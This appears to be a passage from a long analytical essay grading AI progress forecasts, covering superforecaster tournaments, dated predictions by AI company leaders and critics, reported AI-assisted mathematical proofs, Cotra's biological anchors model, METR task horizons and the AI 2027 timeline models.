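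An average answer of 23% could reflect two different beliefs. Every expert might be certain that 23 of 100 panel members will call progress rapid, in which case no expert sees any chance that most of the panel will. Or every expert might see a 23% chance that all 100 members will choose "rapid" and a 77% chance that none will. Someone planning for rapid progress would want to know which of these the experts had in mind.

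### Why the forecasts were too slow

Superforecasters developed their skills mainly on political and economic questions with short deadlines. Forecasting that things will stay roughly as they are usually works on such questions, because most threatened wars don't start and most governments survive the year. The same approach leads to poor forecasts when a technology is improving quickly.

Test scores are also easy to misjudge, because they often rise slowly, then quickly, then slowly again. Suppose a program's score on a hard test goes from 2% to 5% in a year. A forecaster who adds three points a year will expect 17% after another four years. A forecaster who assumes that the odds of a right answer grow by the same factor each year will expect 70%. The odds were 1 to 49 at 2% and 1 to 19 at 5%, so they grew by a factor of about 2.6. Both forecasts fit the two measurements, which are too few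 to show that either is wrong.

Technical analysis could have helped here. In early 2022, Jaime Sevilla and colleagues published data showing that the computing power used to train notable AI systems had doubled about every six months since 2010. At that rate, it would grow 256-fold in four years. Other researchers had shown that language models got steadily better at predicting text when trained with more computing power and data. Together, these findings gave forecasters good reason to expect large gains on tests of language and mathematics.

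They had no exact forecast, though. Nobody had a reliable formula for predicting MATH scores from improvements in text prediction, and the growth in computing power depended on companies continuing to pay for it. The tournament closed on 31 October 2022, a month before ChatGPT came out and helped bring far more money into the field. Companies also found new methods, such as training models to reason at length before they answer. A careful analysis in 2022 could have justified odds higher than 2% for an Olympiad gold medal by 2025, but it could hardly have made the medal look certain.

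The tournament's participants spent months on their forecasts and discussed them with specialists, but they still expected AI to progress more slowly than it did. A group's average forecast reflects what its members know, so if few of them have worked out how fast AI's inputs are growing and how much that growth improves AI's capabilities, the average will leave out most of that information.

The AI forecasts that can be checked so far are mostly about mathematics, coding and language, where a program can practise on millions of examples and a computer can often check its answers. Their results are not a reason to move every AI forecast closer, because tasks such as folding laundry or running a company don't offer the same opportunities for practice and checking. Accuracy in forecasting test scores also doesn't show whose view of AGI is right. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict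 2025 AI progress* divided respondents to a survey about that year into those who expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030 and those who expected it later. The two groups were about equally accurate. Those who expected it later did slightly better, but the difference could easily be due to chance.

People can agree on next year's AI benchmark scores and still disagree by decades about when AGI will arrive, because they disagree about what those scores will lead to. A good record of predicting scores a year ahead is therefore weak support for a forecast that AGI will arrive in the 2040s.

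### Forecasts about jobs and growth

The same groups have also predicted how AI will affect work and the economy, but their record of predicting test scores doesn't show how accurate these predictions are. For example, software can now match radiologists on some scans, yet hospitals employ more radiologists than before.

In the 2016 survey, researchers expected machines to be able to outperform truck drivers by 2027, shop assistants by 2031 and surgeons by 2053. They expected their own job, AI research, to take much longer to automate, between 80 and 124 years depending on where they had studied, compared with 31 to 46 years for surgery. They may have understood the difficulties of their own work better than those of other jobs, or they may have wanted to believe it was special. These forecasts are about what machines will be able to do, so they don't predict how many people will lose their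 jobs.

LEAP includes more direct questions about AI use. The typical expert expected generative AI to assist with 18% of American working hours in 2030, up from about 4% in late 2024. The typical expert also expected AI to consume 7% of American electricity in 2030 and 12% in 2040, and private AI investment to double from $130 billion in 2024 to $260 billion in 2030.

Driverless taxis made about 0.27% of American ride-hailing trips at the end of 2024, and the typical expert expected them to make 20% by the end of 2030. Since the end of 2024, Waymo's paid rides have grown from roughly 150,000 a week to more than 500,000. If the total number of ride-hailing trips has stayed about the same and Waymo still provides nearly all the driverless ones, the driverless share is now about 0.9%. To reach 20% on time, that share would have to double about every eleven months for the next four years. That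 is close to Waymo's recent pace, but sustaining it would require thousands more cars and permission to operate in many more cities.

Forecasts of economic growth have been more modest. Most economists surveyed by the Forecasting Research Institute in 2026 expected substantial progress in AI but only small departures from past growth rates in the next few years. Similarly, the typical AI researcher surveyed in 2016 gave only a 20% chance that global technological progress would become explosive within two years of machines outperforming people at every task.

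## Dated claims by AI company leaders and their critics

The heads of AI companies often make dated forecasts in interviews and blog posts. They have products to sell, which is a reason to doubt them, but they also see results that outsiders can't. Several of their best-known dates have passed, and so have some of their critics' dates.

### Amodei on computer code

In March 2025, Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, discussed jobs at the Council on Foreign Relations. He spoke of a world in which AI writes 90% of code and said, "I think we will be there in three to six months". He added that AI might write essentially all code within twelve months, though programmers would still decide what the software should do. He did not say how much code AI was writing at the time or how fast that share was growing.

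His deadline was September 2025. Whether he was right depends on whose code we count.

| Whose code | Date | Share written by AI |
|---|---|---|
| Google's new code | October 2024 | More than 25% |
| Google's new code | April 2025 | Well over 30% |
| Google's code | February 2026 | About 50% |
| Code Anthropic accepted into its products and systems | May 2026 | Over 80% |
| Python code by Americans on the website GitHub | December 2024 | About 30% |

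The first four figures come from the companies themselves, and the last is an estimate by Simone Daniotti and colleagues. They don't all measure the same thing. Google's April 2025 figure, for instance, covered code in which engineers had accepted AI suggestions.

In October 2025 Amodei said that his forecast was "absolutely true now" within Anthropic and some of the companies it works with. That is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's figure of just over 80% for the following May, unless he was counting code differently or thinking of particular teams. He had made the forecast while talking about jobs across the economy, so his listeners had no reason to think he meant only his own company. For software in general, the forecast was clearly wrong. If a tenth of the world's code came from companies where AI wrote 90%, and AI wrote 35% of the rest, AI's share of all code would be about 40%.

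Listeners could have roughly checked the forecast that spring. The share of Google's code written by AI had risen from about 25% to about 30% in six months, which multiplied the odds that AI had written a given piece of code by about 1.3. Going from 30% to 90% in the next six months would have required multiplying those odds by 21. This was a good reason to doubt the date, but anyone who relied on it completely would not have foreseen the rise at Anthropic, where the share went from low single digits before February 2025 to over 80% in little more than a year, after the company gave its engineers an AI agent that could write and run code by itself.

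AI can also write a high share of code without taking over the same share of the work. If a programmer still writes 100 lines a day and an AI system adds 900 that nobody would otherwise have written, AI writes 90% of the code while the programmer is as busy as before.

### Musk and Altman on 2025

In March 2024 Elon Musk, who founded the AI company xAI in 2023, posted that AI would "probably be smarter than any single human next year". A month later he said in an interview that a shortage of chips had been holding AI back and that electricity would be the next limit. These are real obstacles, but he did not explain how removing them would produce AI smarter than any single human, or how anyone would recognise it.

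In July 2020, Elon Musk expected AI to be "vastly smarter than humans" in less than five years. By the ordinary meaning of his words, he was wrong. Even in competition mathematics, one of AI's best subjects, Google DeepMind's system scored 35 out of 42 at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, while five teenagers scored a perfect 42. Musk has since moved his date, saying in January 2026 that AI might be smarter than any human by the end of that year and would be by the end of 2027.

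Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, made a cautious forecast in a January 2025 blog post. He wrote that "we may see the first AI agents 'join the workforce'" that year and materially change what companies produce. An agent is an AI system that carries out a task over many steps with little supervision. Many programmers were using agents by the end of 2025, so the claim about joining the workforce has some support, but there is less for the claim about what companies produce. In October 2025 Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, said that agents still didn't work well enough for people to use them as they would an employee.

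Altman wrote "may", so a strict scorer can't mark him wrong. His Brier score would depend on the probability he had in mind, as with Lockheed's "anticipates". Readers probably understood him to mean a probability close to 90%, since the head of OpenAI was describing what his own company was about to release.

He did better in June 2025, when he wrote that 2026 would "likely see the arrival of systems that can figure out novel insights". The mathematical results of autumn 2026 support that forecast.

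### Marcus's record

Gary Marcus, an American cognitive scientist, is among the best-known critics of claims that AGI is near. In April 2024 he offered to bet Musk $1 million that AI would not be smarter than the smartest human by the end of 2025. Musk did not take the bet, which Marcus would have won.

| Made | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| March 2024 | No GPT-5 in 2024, or a disappointing one | Right; OpenAI released it in August 2025 |
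| March 2024 | No massive advance in 2024 | Disputed |
| March 2024 | No robust cure in 2024 for AI systems making things up | Right |
| January 2025 | No AGI in 2025 | Right by most definitions |
| January 2025 | Agents unreliable in 2025, except perhaps in very narrow uses | Mostly right, but programming was a large exception |
| Summer 2025 | Language models' main weaknesses won't all be solved in 24 to 36 months | Open until 2027 or 2028 |

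The disputed forecast centers on o3, a model that OpenAI trained to reason at length before answering and announced in December 2024. According to Epoch AI, o3 raised the best score on the FrontierMath problems from 2% to 24%. That was a large advance in mathematics, but not in everything people use language models for.

Marcus had technical reasons for his summer 2025 forecast. In a draft essay that he later published as part of *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity*, he listed specific failures, such as illegal chess moves, poor planning and trouble with unfamiliar situations. He pointed out that nobody had a principled solution to any of them, and wrote that expecting all of them to be solved in two to three years "beggars belief".

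Unlike Musk, Marcus specified exactly what researchers should test. But his forecast is also safe, because it would be true if even one weakness remained. If ten weaknesses each had an independent 80% chance of disappearing in time, the chance of all ten disappearing would be only about 11%. Marcus could therefore be right even if AI improved enormously.

He was less cautious about science, writing in the same draft that he saw no evidence that AI could outcompete human scientists and technologists at anything except menial work. Within about fifteen months, AI systems were producing proofs that mathematicians had failed to find for decades.

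### Schmidt's forecast and the proofs of autumn 2026

In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Benjamin Todd (2026) writes that Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, was among the few people who foresaw this. Todd dates Schmidt's forecast to July 2025 and reports that Marcus called it "pure fantasy".

Schmidt had made similar claims that April, when he said in a talk that within a year AI would match the very best graduate students in mathematics and replace the vast majority of programmers. The first claim was roughly right and the second was wrong, so quoting only one of them makes him seem more or less accurate than he was.

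Most experts had expected much slower progress in mathematics. Todd reports that in December 2024 the typical AI researcher expected AI to solve an unsolved problem such as a Millennium Prize problem around 2054. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million for solving each of these seven problems. By late November 2026, AI systems had contributed to claimed solutions of two of the problems and of half of a third.

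How much this counts against Marcus and the surveyed researchers depends on whether the proofs are correct. Much of the checking relies on Lean, a language in which people or AI systems write proofs that a computer can check step by step. Lean can establish that a conclusion follows from its assumptions, but people still have to confirm that the conclusion is the one mathematicians wanted and that nobody added an unproved assumption.

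The proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the pattern of the prime numbers, has passed the most thorough checks. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released the proof, about 17 million lines of Lean, on 20 November. Volunteers certified it the next day in the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Dozens of people had compiled the code without errors. Two separate tools confirmed that it proved the standard statement, and several independent programs accepted the proof.

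Andrew Sutherland of MIT also checked all 175,187 files and found that the main theorems relied only on Lean's three standard axioms, according to unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026). An error in the logic is therefore very unlikely.

Mathematicians have not yet absorbed the argument, though. The Clay Institute still listed the Riemann Hypothesis as unsolved on 22 November. Its rules require publication, general acceptance and a wait of at least two years, according to IBTimes Australia's *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Prove Riemann Hypothesis*. The proof may become easier to read, because Anthropic has since used Claude to cut it to 76,000 lines, according to Zvi's newsletter *AI #196*.

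It is also unclear how much of the credit belongs to the AI. Alpöge says he steered the research towards a promising approach, but he also wrote that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line", as quoted in Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Anthropic was about to go public, so it had a reason to welcome that description.

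OpenAI's result on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, is less settled. The company's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) announced that an internal AI system had proved that the equations can break down in finite time. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) accepted the claim in its headline but noted that the result was controversial.

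In October a team led by Anders Hansen at the University of Cambridge showed that the Lean code did not match the written proof. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, Hansen thinks the code probably contains a solution. OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs.

The proof also uses an outside force acting on the fluid. IT之家's *OpenAI 纳维-斯托克斯方程证明方法被指与官方叙事不符* explains that the official problem allows such a force, but that many mathematicians care more about the case without one, which remains open.

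OpenAI's third claim is about Yang–Mills theory, which physicists use to describe three of the four fundamental forces. Solving the prize problem requires showing that the theory is mathematically sound and that it predicts no massless particles. OpenAI claimed to have shown only the first. On 10 November, five outside physicists convened by the company said they were satisfied after checking that the Lean code matched the problem. They also said "we do not claim to fully understand" the 1,147-page written proof, which nobody had yet published, according to Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy*.

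OpenAI also announced a disproof of the exponential time hypothesis, a widely held belief about the minimum time computers need to solve certain logic problems. SMARTmania's *Umělá inteligence prý vyvrátila klíčovou hypotézu z roku 1999* reported that the experts reviewing the disproof, including two who had proposed the hypothesis, stressed that their participation was not a certification.

The Riemann proof alone makes "pure fantasy" look clearly wrong, even if Alpöge deserves much of the credit. It is also relevant to a bet that Marcus offered Musk in 2022 about whether AGI would arrive by 2029. One of his five tests was whether AI could turn any ordinary written proof into a form a computer can check. AI systems can now do this for some very hard proofs, but Hansen's finding shows why faithful translation matters.

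### Why a list of failures is not a record

Several websites now collect dated claims about AI. They are useful for finding old statements, but readers can't judge from most of them how reliable the speakers are.

The Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions (2026) lets visitors filter its entries by "Closed (falsified)" or "Open", but has no category for forecasts that came true. Every settled forecast on the site is therefore a failure, however good the forecasters were.

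A list of failed predictions can rank forecasters in the wrong order. Suppose one person makes 100 predictions and gets 80 right, while another makes 20 and gets 5 right. The list will show 20 mistakes by the first and 15 by the second, so the better forecaster will look worse. A list of only the sceptics' mistakes, such as claims that AI would never do something it now does, has the same problem.

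The archive's editors also turned some remarks into forecasts with deadlines. In 2016 the AI researcher Andrew Ng said that AI could probably automate any mental task that takes a person less than a second "either now or in the near future". The editors set the deadline at 2021. That year, 2016, Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Facebook, said that one of the company's goals for the next five to ten years was to exceed human-level vision, hearing, language and general cognition. The editors marked this as a failed prediction. The archive also includes Marvin Minsky's 1970 forecast of human-level AI within eight years, which he denied making.

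By 4 September, AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) had settled five of the eleven forecasts it tracks and judged one correct, a hit rate of 20%. Its editors choose "the loudest public predictions", so the sample favours bold claims. Five cases are also too few to show much, since even in a random sample, one success in five would be compatible with a true hit rate anywhere from about 1% to 72%.

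The four misses are the forecasts by Amodei, Musk and Altman for 2025 and Geoffrey Hinton's on radiologists. The one success is Eliezer Yudkowsky's forecast that AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. But Yudkowsky thought this was unlikely. He gave it about a 16% chance, in a disagreement with the AI researcher Paul Christiano, who gave it about 8%.

A score that ignores probabilities can also be too harsh. In November 2026, the newsletter writer Zvi warned in *AI #194* that if 2027 passes without upheaval, people will unfairly dismiss everyone who saw a real chance of it. He accepts that these forecasters should lose some credibility.

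How much credibility forecasters should lose when a predicted event doesn't happen depends on the probability they gave it. Suppose a listener trusts two forecasters equally, and one gives upheaval in 2027 a 30% chance while the other gives it 5%. If nothing happens, the listener's confidence that the first forecaster has the better view should fall from 50% to about 42%. If the first forecaster had said 90%, it should fall to about 10%. When company leaders name a date without a probability, listeners can't make this calculation.

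### Todd's comparison

Todd tried to cover a wider range of forecasters. Looking back over the 18 months to October 2026, he concluded that superforecasters and the public had underestimated AI progress most, that AI experts had underestimated it less, and that company leaders had been slightly too optimistic. As a rule of thumb, he suggests that what the leaders expected in six months usually took six to 18 months.

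Much of his evidence comes from LEAP, the monthly forecasting panel he joined in August 2025. He predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026, higher than most of the panel expected. AI reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. On LiveCodeBench Pro, a set of difficult programming problems, he predicted 23% by the end of 2026, but AI had already reached 53% by the end of 2025.

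The forecasters also underestimated revenue. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have combined revenue of $90 billion a year by the end of 2026, but the companies passed $100 billion by July.

Other forecasts for 2025 were much closer. Epoch AI examined a survey whose typical respondent predicted 40% on FrontierMath by the end of that year, and the result was 40.7%. Respondents predicted 60% on OSWorld, a test of simple computer tasks, and AI reached 72.6%. Their largest error was on Cybench, a test of hacking skills, where they were 20 points too low. Some groups of forecasters did anticipate the progress, so "almost everyone" is too strong. The survey's respondents may have followed AI more closely than the superforecasters did.

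Todd's ranking of experts above superforecasters also applies only to AI, since the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found the two groups about equally accurate across all 38 near-term questions.

His conclusion about company leaders is harder to test because it depends on which statements he counts. Amodei's code forecast fits the rule of thumb for Anthropic's own code, if we accept "over 80%" as close enough to 90%, but not for software in general. The rule is too vague to be useful for longer forecasts because it allows up to three times the original period. Musk's 2024 forecast gave AI about 21 months, so the rule would give him until the middle of 2029.

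AI progress sped up in 2024, and forecasters didn't yet know whether the faster pace would last. Todd says many of his own forecasts fell halfway between the old trend and the new one. Someone who always predicts rapid progress will do well in a fast period but badly in a slow one, so eighteen months of fast progress can't show who would notice a slowdown. The questions also aren't independent of each other, and neither were those in the superforecasters' tournament.

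Todd also has a stake in the answer. He co-founded 80,000 Hours, a charity that encourages people to work on risks from AI. In March 2025 he published an article arguing that there was a significant chance of AGI by 2030, and many readers accused him of believing company hype. A finding that nearly everyone was too cautious helps vindicate him. But he also published his own mistakes, including a forecast that AI had only a 7% chance of solving a major open mathematics problem by the end of 2027, which he now calls "woefully off".

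### Better machines and a changed world

In November 2026, the American writer Richard Hanania distinguished the prediction that AI will improve very fast from the prediction that it will transform the world. He thinks the first prediction was clearly right, which makes it more puzzling to him that he sees so little growth, job loss or change in daily life.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor had already made a similar distinction in their guide to AI as Normal Technology. They argue that technical capabilities are easier to predict than social effects, which depend on how people and institutions respond. For example, many people expected AI to be used to manipulate elections, but this did not happen on the scale they feared. Few foresaw that some users would form attachments to chatbots or develop delusions while talking to them.

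The leaders' own forecasts fit this distinction fairly well. Schmidt was roughly right about mathematical ability and wrong about programmers' jobs. Altman's forecast about novel insights was more accurate than his forecast about what companies would produce. Amodei's 90% forecast depended on both how well Claude could program and how quickly other companies would adopt AI.

Altman has since conceded in a podcast that the whole industry, including OpenAI, overestimated how fast AI would change the economy. He said he had expected the world to change quickly after OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023. Instead, people kept buying from the same companies and using the same tools, according to SMARTmania's *Šéf ChatGPT*.

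However, some forecasts about society were accurate or too cautious. The superforecasters underestimated AI companies' revenue. Most forecasters on Todd's panel expected AI to assist with 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025, and the actual figure was 5.7%. Todd and most other forecasters correctly expected no large effect on employment or economic growth by now. The people who did badly were mainly those who expected better AI to disrupt the economy almost at once.

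Others expected a long delay from the start. The blogger Scott Alexander uses the term "diffusion gap" for the time between AI being able to do 90% of office and other knowledge jobs and actually doing half of them. In Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*, he gives a 25% chance that the gap will last less than three years and a 50% chance that it will last less than ten. He notes that personal computers took about 20 years to reach most of the jobs where they were useful. If he is right, AI having little effect on the economy in 2026 is weak evidence against a large effect later.

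Some of the leaders' boldest forecasts about jobs are also unresolved. In May 2025 Amodei said that within one to five years AI could eliminate half of all entry-level office jobs and push unemployment to 10–20%. Nobody can score that forecast until 2030, and even then people may disagree about whether he was wrong, because he said "could".

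## Timeline models of AI, audited and graded

Company leaders rarely explain how they arrive at a date. Some AI forecasters publish their whole calculation, so anyone can change an assumption and see how far the date moves. This has made their mistakes much easier to find. It is harder to tell whether publishing has made their dates more accurate, because nobody can yet score a forecast of when AGI will arrive.

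### Biological anchors

Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, wrote the most influential AI forecast of the early 2020s, *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (Cotra, 2020). It forecasts the arrival of "transformative AI", meaning AI that changes the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Cotra estimated how much computation it would take to train such a system and how much a developer could afford each year. Her forecast is the first year in which a developer could afford enough.

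To estimate the requirement, Cotra first estimated how much computation the human brain performs. She then estimated how much computation it would take, with 2020 methods, to train a neural network that performs as much. Nobody knew how much training such a network would need, so she considered six possibilities.

| Anchor | Computation needed for training | Operations, with 2020 methods | Halving time |
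|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | What one human brain performs while growing up | 10²⁸ | 3.5 years |
| Short horizon | Enough to train a brain-sized network on tasks lasting seconds | 10³¹ | 3 years |
| Genome | Enough to train a network with about as many adjustable numbers as the genome has bytes | 3 × 10³³ | 3 years |
| Medium horizon | Enough to train a brain-sized network on tasks lasting hours or days | 3 × 10³⁴ | 2 years |
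| Long horizon | Enough to train a brain-sized network on tasks lasting months or years | 10³⁸ | 2 years |
| Evolution | What all animals' nervous systems performed while humans evolved | 10⁴¹ | 2 years |

The last column shows how quickly she expected better methods to halve each requirement. She also assumed a limit to the total reduction, for example 100-fold for the lifetime requirement and 100,000-fold for the evolution requirement.

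The largest requirement is ten trillion times the smallest, so the result depends heavily on how much weight each anchor gets. Cotra divided 90% of her probability among the six anchors and kept 10% for the possibility that all were far too low, according to Epoch AI's *Grokking Bioanchors*.

She then projected how much computation developers could afford, from the falling price of computing and the growth in spending on AI. In 2020 the most advanced system, OpenAI's GPT-3, had taken about 10²³ operations to train. *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds* gives the report's median requirement as 10³⁵, a trillion times as much. If the computation a developer can afford, adjusted for better methods, grows by a factor of *g* each year, the time needed to close that gap is

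*t* = log₁₀(10³⁵ ÷ 10²³) ÷ log₁₀(*g*) = 12 ÷ log₁₀(*g*).

If computation grows 3.6-fold each year and better methods make it 1.3 times as effective each year, *g* is about 4.7 and the gap closes after 18 years, in 2038. Cotra's date was later because she expected spending to grow more slowly as it approached the limit of what a company could pay. She estimated a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100, according to *Biological Anchors*, a summary by the blogger Scott Alexander.

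Her colleague Holden Karnofsky, who scored the science fiction writers, defended the method in *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines* as a way to set limits on when transformative AI might come. He did not treat 2052 as a precise prediction, but most people who cited the report cited that date.

### Which inputs were wrong

In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, Alexander (2026) reviewed the forecast six years later. He thinks most of Cotra's premises held up. AI improved mainly because companies trained it with more computation, and her estimates of the growth in spending and the fall in the price of computing were close. But he considers her date about twenty years too late, since most people in the debate now expect AGI between the late 2020s and the 2040s. Cotra had moved her median to 2040 by 2022.

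Most of the error came from underestimating how quickly better methods would make computation more effective. Cotra had expected a gain of about 30% each year, and the actual figure was about 200%. Alexander takes this comparison from a 2025 report card by John Crox, who checked the model's assumptions against data collected by Epoch AI. In the simplified calculation, changing the annual growth factor for better methods from 1.3 to 3.0 raises *g* to 10.8 and moves the date from 2038 to early 2032. The correction would matter more if hardware and spending grew more slowly. If the amount of computation only doubled each year, it would shorten the wait from 29 years to 15.

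Cotra based her 30% mainly on a study of how efficiently programs could recognise images. By 2019 the best program could match AlexNet, a program from 2012, with 44 times less computation, so the requirement had halved about every 16 months. Cotra thought progress towards transformative AI would be slower, because nobody could measure and optimise it directly, so she chose halving times of two to three and a half years. Researchers have since found that methods improve much faster on hard tasks than on easy ones, and matching a seven-year-old image program was an easy task.

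Even the unadjusted halving time of 16 months would have been too long. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists three later estimates for language models, which correspond to halving times of 8, 7.5 and 6 months. Their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because the six-month figure is a guess by Dario Amodei and the other two come from different measurements, one of them based on prices.

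Cotra had warned that she had spent less time on this input than on any other main part of the model, and that many readers would want to change it. She had clearly shown readers where to look for the mistake, and this is what supporters of technical analysis hope a report will do.

Another doubtful input is Cotra's estimate that the AI methods of 2020 were about 300 times less efficient than the brain. Cotra reached it partly by comparing other machines with living things, such as dialysis machines with kidneys and solar panels with leaves. In *Open Thread 422*, Alexander passes on an objection from a reader, David Schneider-Joseph, that most of these comparisons had little to do with AI in 2020, so they would have given much the same answer in 2000 or 2040.

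The same model could also produce very different dates when given different inputs. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who later led AI 2027, recalls that he changed the numbers in Cotra's spreadsheet to match his own views and got a median of about 2030. *Who's right about inputs to the biological anchors model?* compared Cotra's inputs with those of forecasters in the 2022 tournament. Among the shared inputs, the growth rate of spending accounted for most of the difference in dates. The model therefore at least allowed people who disagreed about AGI to identify which input they disagreed about.

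### Whether the method failed too

*Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors* argues that blaming a single bad input is too generous. Rough estimates with several steps often work because the errors partly cancel. If each of five inputs is typically wrong by a factor of two, the product is typically wrong by a factor of about 4.6. But this cancellation only helps when someone can guess each input to within a factor of two, and nobody could do that for the computation AGI requires. Averaging six anchors doesn't help if none of them is related to how people build AI.

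The evolution anchor is the easiest to criticize. More than 90% of its computation comes from nematodes, tiny worms, and it is hard to see why the number of worms in the soil should affect the cost of training an AI system. Alexander answers that the highest and lowest anchors cancel out, so removing them hardly changes the date. That defends the date, but the critic is objecting to the process, which produced one irrelevant anchor and may have produced others.

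*Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors* attributes much of AI's recent progress to letting models reason at length before they answer, which uses computation after training. Each new GPT model had taken roughly 100 times as much computation to train as the one before, but GPT-5 took only about two and a half times as much as GPT-4, according to Epoch AI estimates that the post takes from an AI-written summary. If that is right, Cotra's model left out an important source of progress. A commenter replied that long reasoning soon becomes more expensive than hiring people, so it can't replace larger training runs for long.

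The critic concludes that only accuracy counts, and that Eliezer Yudkowsky, who rejected the whole approach and expected AGI sooner, was right. It is too early to say whether he was. Yudkowsky did not publish probabilities to compare with Cotra's, and Alexander's "twenty years" is the gap between her forecast and newer ones, which could also be wrong. Alexander also co-wrote AI 2027, so he has a public stake in early dates.

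Cotra's forecast looks better compared with others of its time. She gave transformative AI a 50% chance by 2052. The superforecasters in the 2022 tournament gave AGI a 21% chance by 2050, and the AI researchers surveyed that year had a median of 2060. If AGI arrives in 2045 and counts as transformative, Cotra's Brier score will be 0.25 and the superforecasters' will be 0.62 (lower is better). If it hasn't arrived by 2052, the superforecasters will have the better score.

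### Extending METR's task horizon

Cotra had to guess how far AI still had to go. METR's task horizon is a more direct measurement. METR tests AI systems on tasks of varying length, mostly in software and AI research. The systems succeed less often on longer tasks, so METR fits a curve to the results and reports the task length at which a system succeeds half the time.

In its January 2026 table, METR put the horizon of Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic had released in November 2025, at 320 minutes. To see when AI might handle tasks that take a person a working month, or 167 hours, convert the month to 10,020 minutes and count the doublings:

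log₂(10,020 ÷ 320) ≈ 5.

METR's table lists a doubling time of 89 days for the period since 2024 and 196 days for the period since 2019. Five doublings from November 2025 would bring AI to tasks that take a person a working month. They would take about 15 months at the faster rate, ending in February 2027, and about 32 months at the slower rate, ending in July 2028.

The starting value matters less than the doubling time. In March 2026, METR corrected its method, which lowered some recent horizons by up to 20%. Starting from 256 minutes instead of 320 delays the date by one month at the faster rate and two months at the slower one.

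Requiring a higher success rate makes a bigger difference. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, had a horizon of 60 minutes at a 50% success rate but only 15 minutes at 80%. If this fourfold gap persists, reaching a working month at 80% takes two more doublings, for a total of about 20 months at the faster rate or 45 at the slower. An employer might well consider even 80% too low for a month of unsupervised work.

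So far, the faster rate has fitted better. METR estimated a horizon of at least 16 hours for Claude Mythos Preview, which it tested in March 2026. Sixteen hours is three times 320 minutes, a level the faster rate would have reached in mid-April and the slower rate in October. But METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable because it has too few tasks that long, so the trend is hardest to check at the lengths that matter most for forecasts of AGI.

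A horizon also depends on who was timed and on what tasks. Titotal points out in *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* that the people METR timed were not top experts and did not know the tasks beforehand. Experts doing familiar work would have been faster, so the horizons would have been much shorter. METR's tasks also tend to have clear instructions and an automatic way to check the answer, and they leave out choosing what to work on, which is part of a researcher's month. Five doublings would produce an AI that can do month-long tasks of METR's kind, but a forecaster needs further evidence to say that it could do a researcher's job.

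### How AI 2027 gets from a horizon to a date

In April 2025 the AI Futures Project, a group led by Kokotajlo, published *AI 2027*, a month-by-month story in which AI becomes superintelligent in 2027. The story has two endings, depending on what governments do, and in one of them AI kills everyone. The group said almost a million people visited the website within a few weeks. One of the story's five research supplements forecasts when a "superhuman coder" will arrive, meaning an AI that does an AI researcher's coding 30 times as fast and 30 times as cheaply as a person. In the story this happens in March 2027. None of its authors considered 2027 the median year for superintelligence, but all of them thought it plausible.

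Eli Lifland and Nikola Jurkovic made the main estimates for this supplement. The simpler of its two models starts with the 80% horizon of 15 minutes in early 2025. Each forecaster chose the horizon at which he thought an AI would be a superhuman coder. Jurkovic chose 1.5 months of human work, while Lifland chose ten years to allow for the difference between METR's tasks and real research.

The model uses a doubling time of 4.5 months. In about 40% of the simulations this stays the same. In another 40% or so, each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. The total time for *n* doublings is then

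*t* = 4.5 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) ÷ 0.1 months.

| Threshold | Doublings from 15 minutes | If each takes 4.5 months | If each takes 10% less time than the last |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 months (Jurkovic) | 10 | 45 months | 29 months |
| 10 years (Lifland) | 16.3 | 73 months | 37 months |

The shrinking doubling time removes most of the disagreement between the forecasters. Their thresholds differ 80-fold, which would add more than two years if the doubling time were constant but adds only eight months because it shrinks.

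The model then adds a few months for the AI to become cheap and fast enough. Finally, it shortens the total time, because better AI should help people develop AI. Progress is slightly faster than normal at the start and speeds up as the superhuman coder gets closer. The model adds up this progress day by day until it reaches the goal. It repeats this many times with different values for the uncertain inputs, which gives a range of dates.

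The forecasters preferred their other model, "benchmarks and gaps". It starts when AI matches the best human on RE-Bench, METR's test of AI research engineering. The horizon then grows until AI can handle software projects that take people about a month. Finally, the model adds time for AI to close several remaining gaps between doing those projects and doing the whole job, such as working with larger and more complicated code. In their central estimates, the horizon stage takes about 18 months and the gaps take about 24.

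### Titotal's audit

Titotal, a pseudonymous computational physicist who read the program as well as the text, mainly objects to the accelerating curve. If each doubling takes 10% less time than the last, even an infinite number of doublings takes only 45 months, so the curve reaches infinity before the end of the decade wherever it starts. When a Reddit user lowered the starting horizon from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds, the full model's most likely date for a superhuman coder was still 2026. On the accelerating curve alone, an AI with this horizon, 60 billion times shorter, would reach Jurkovic's threshold only about 15 months later.

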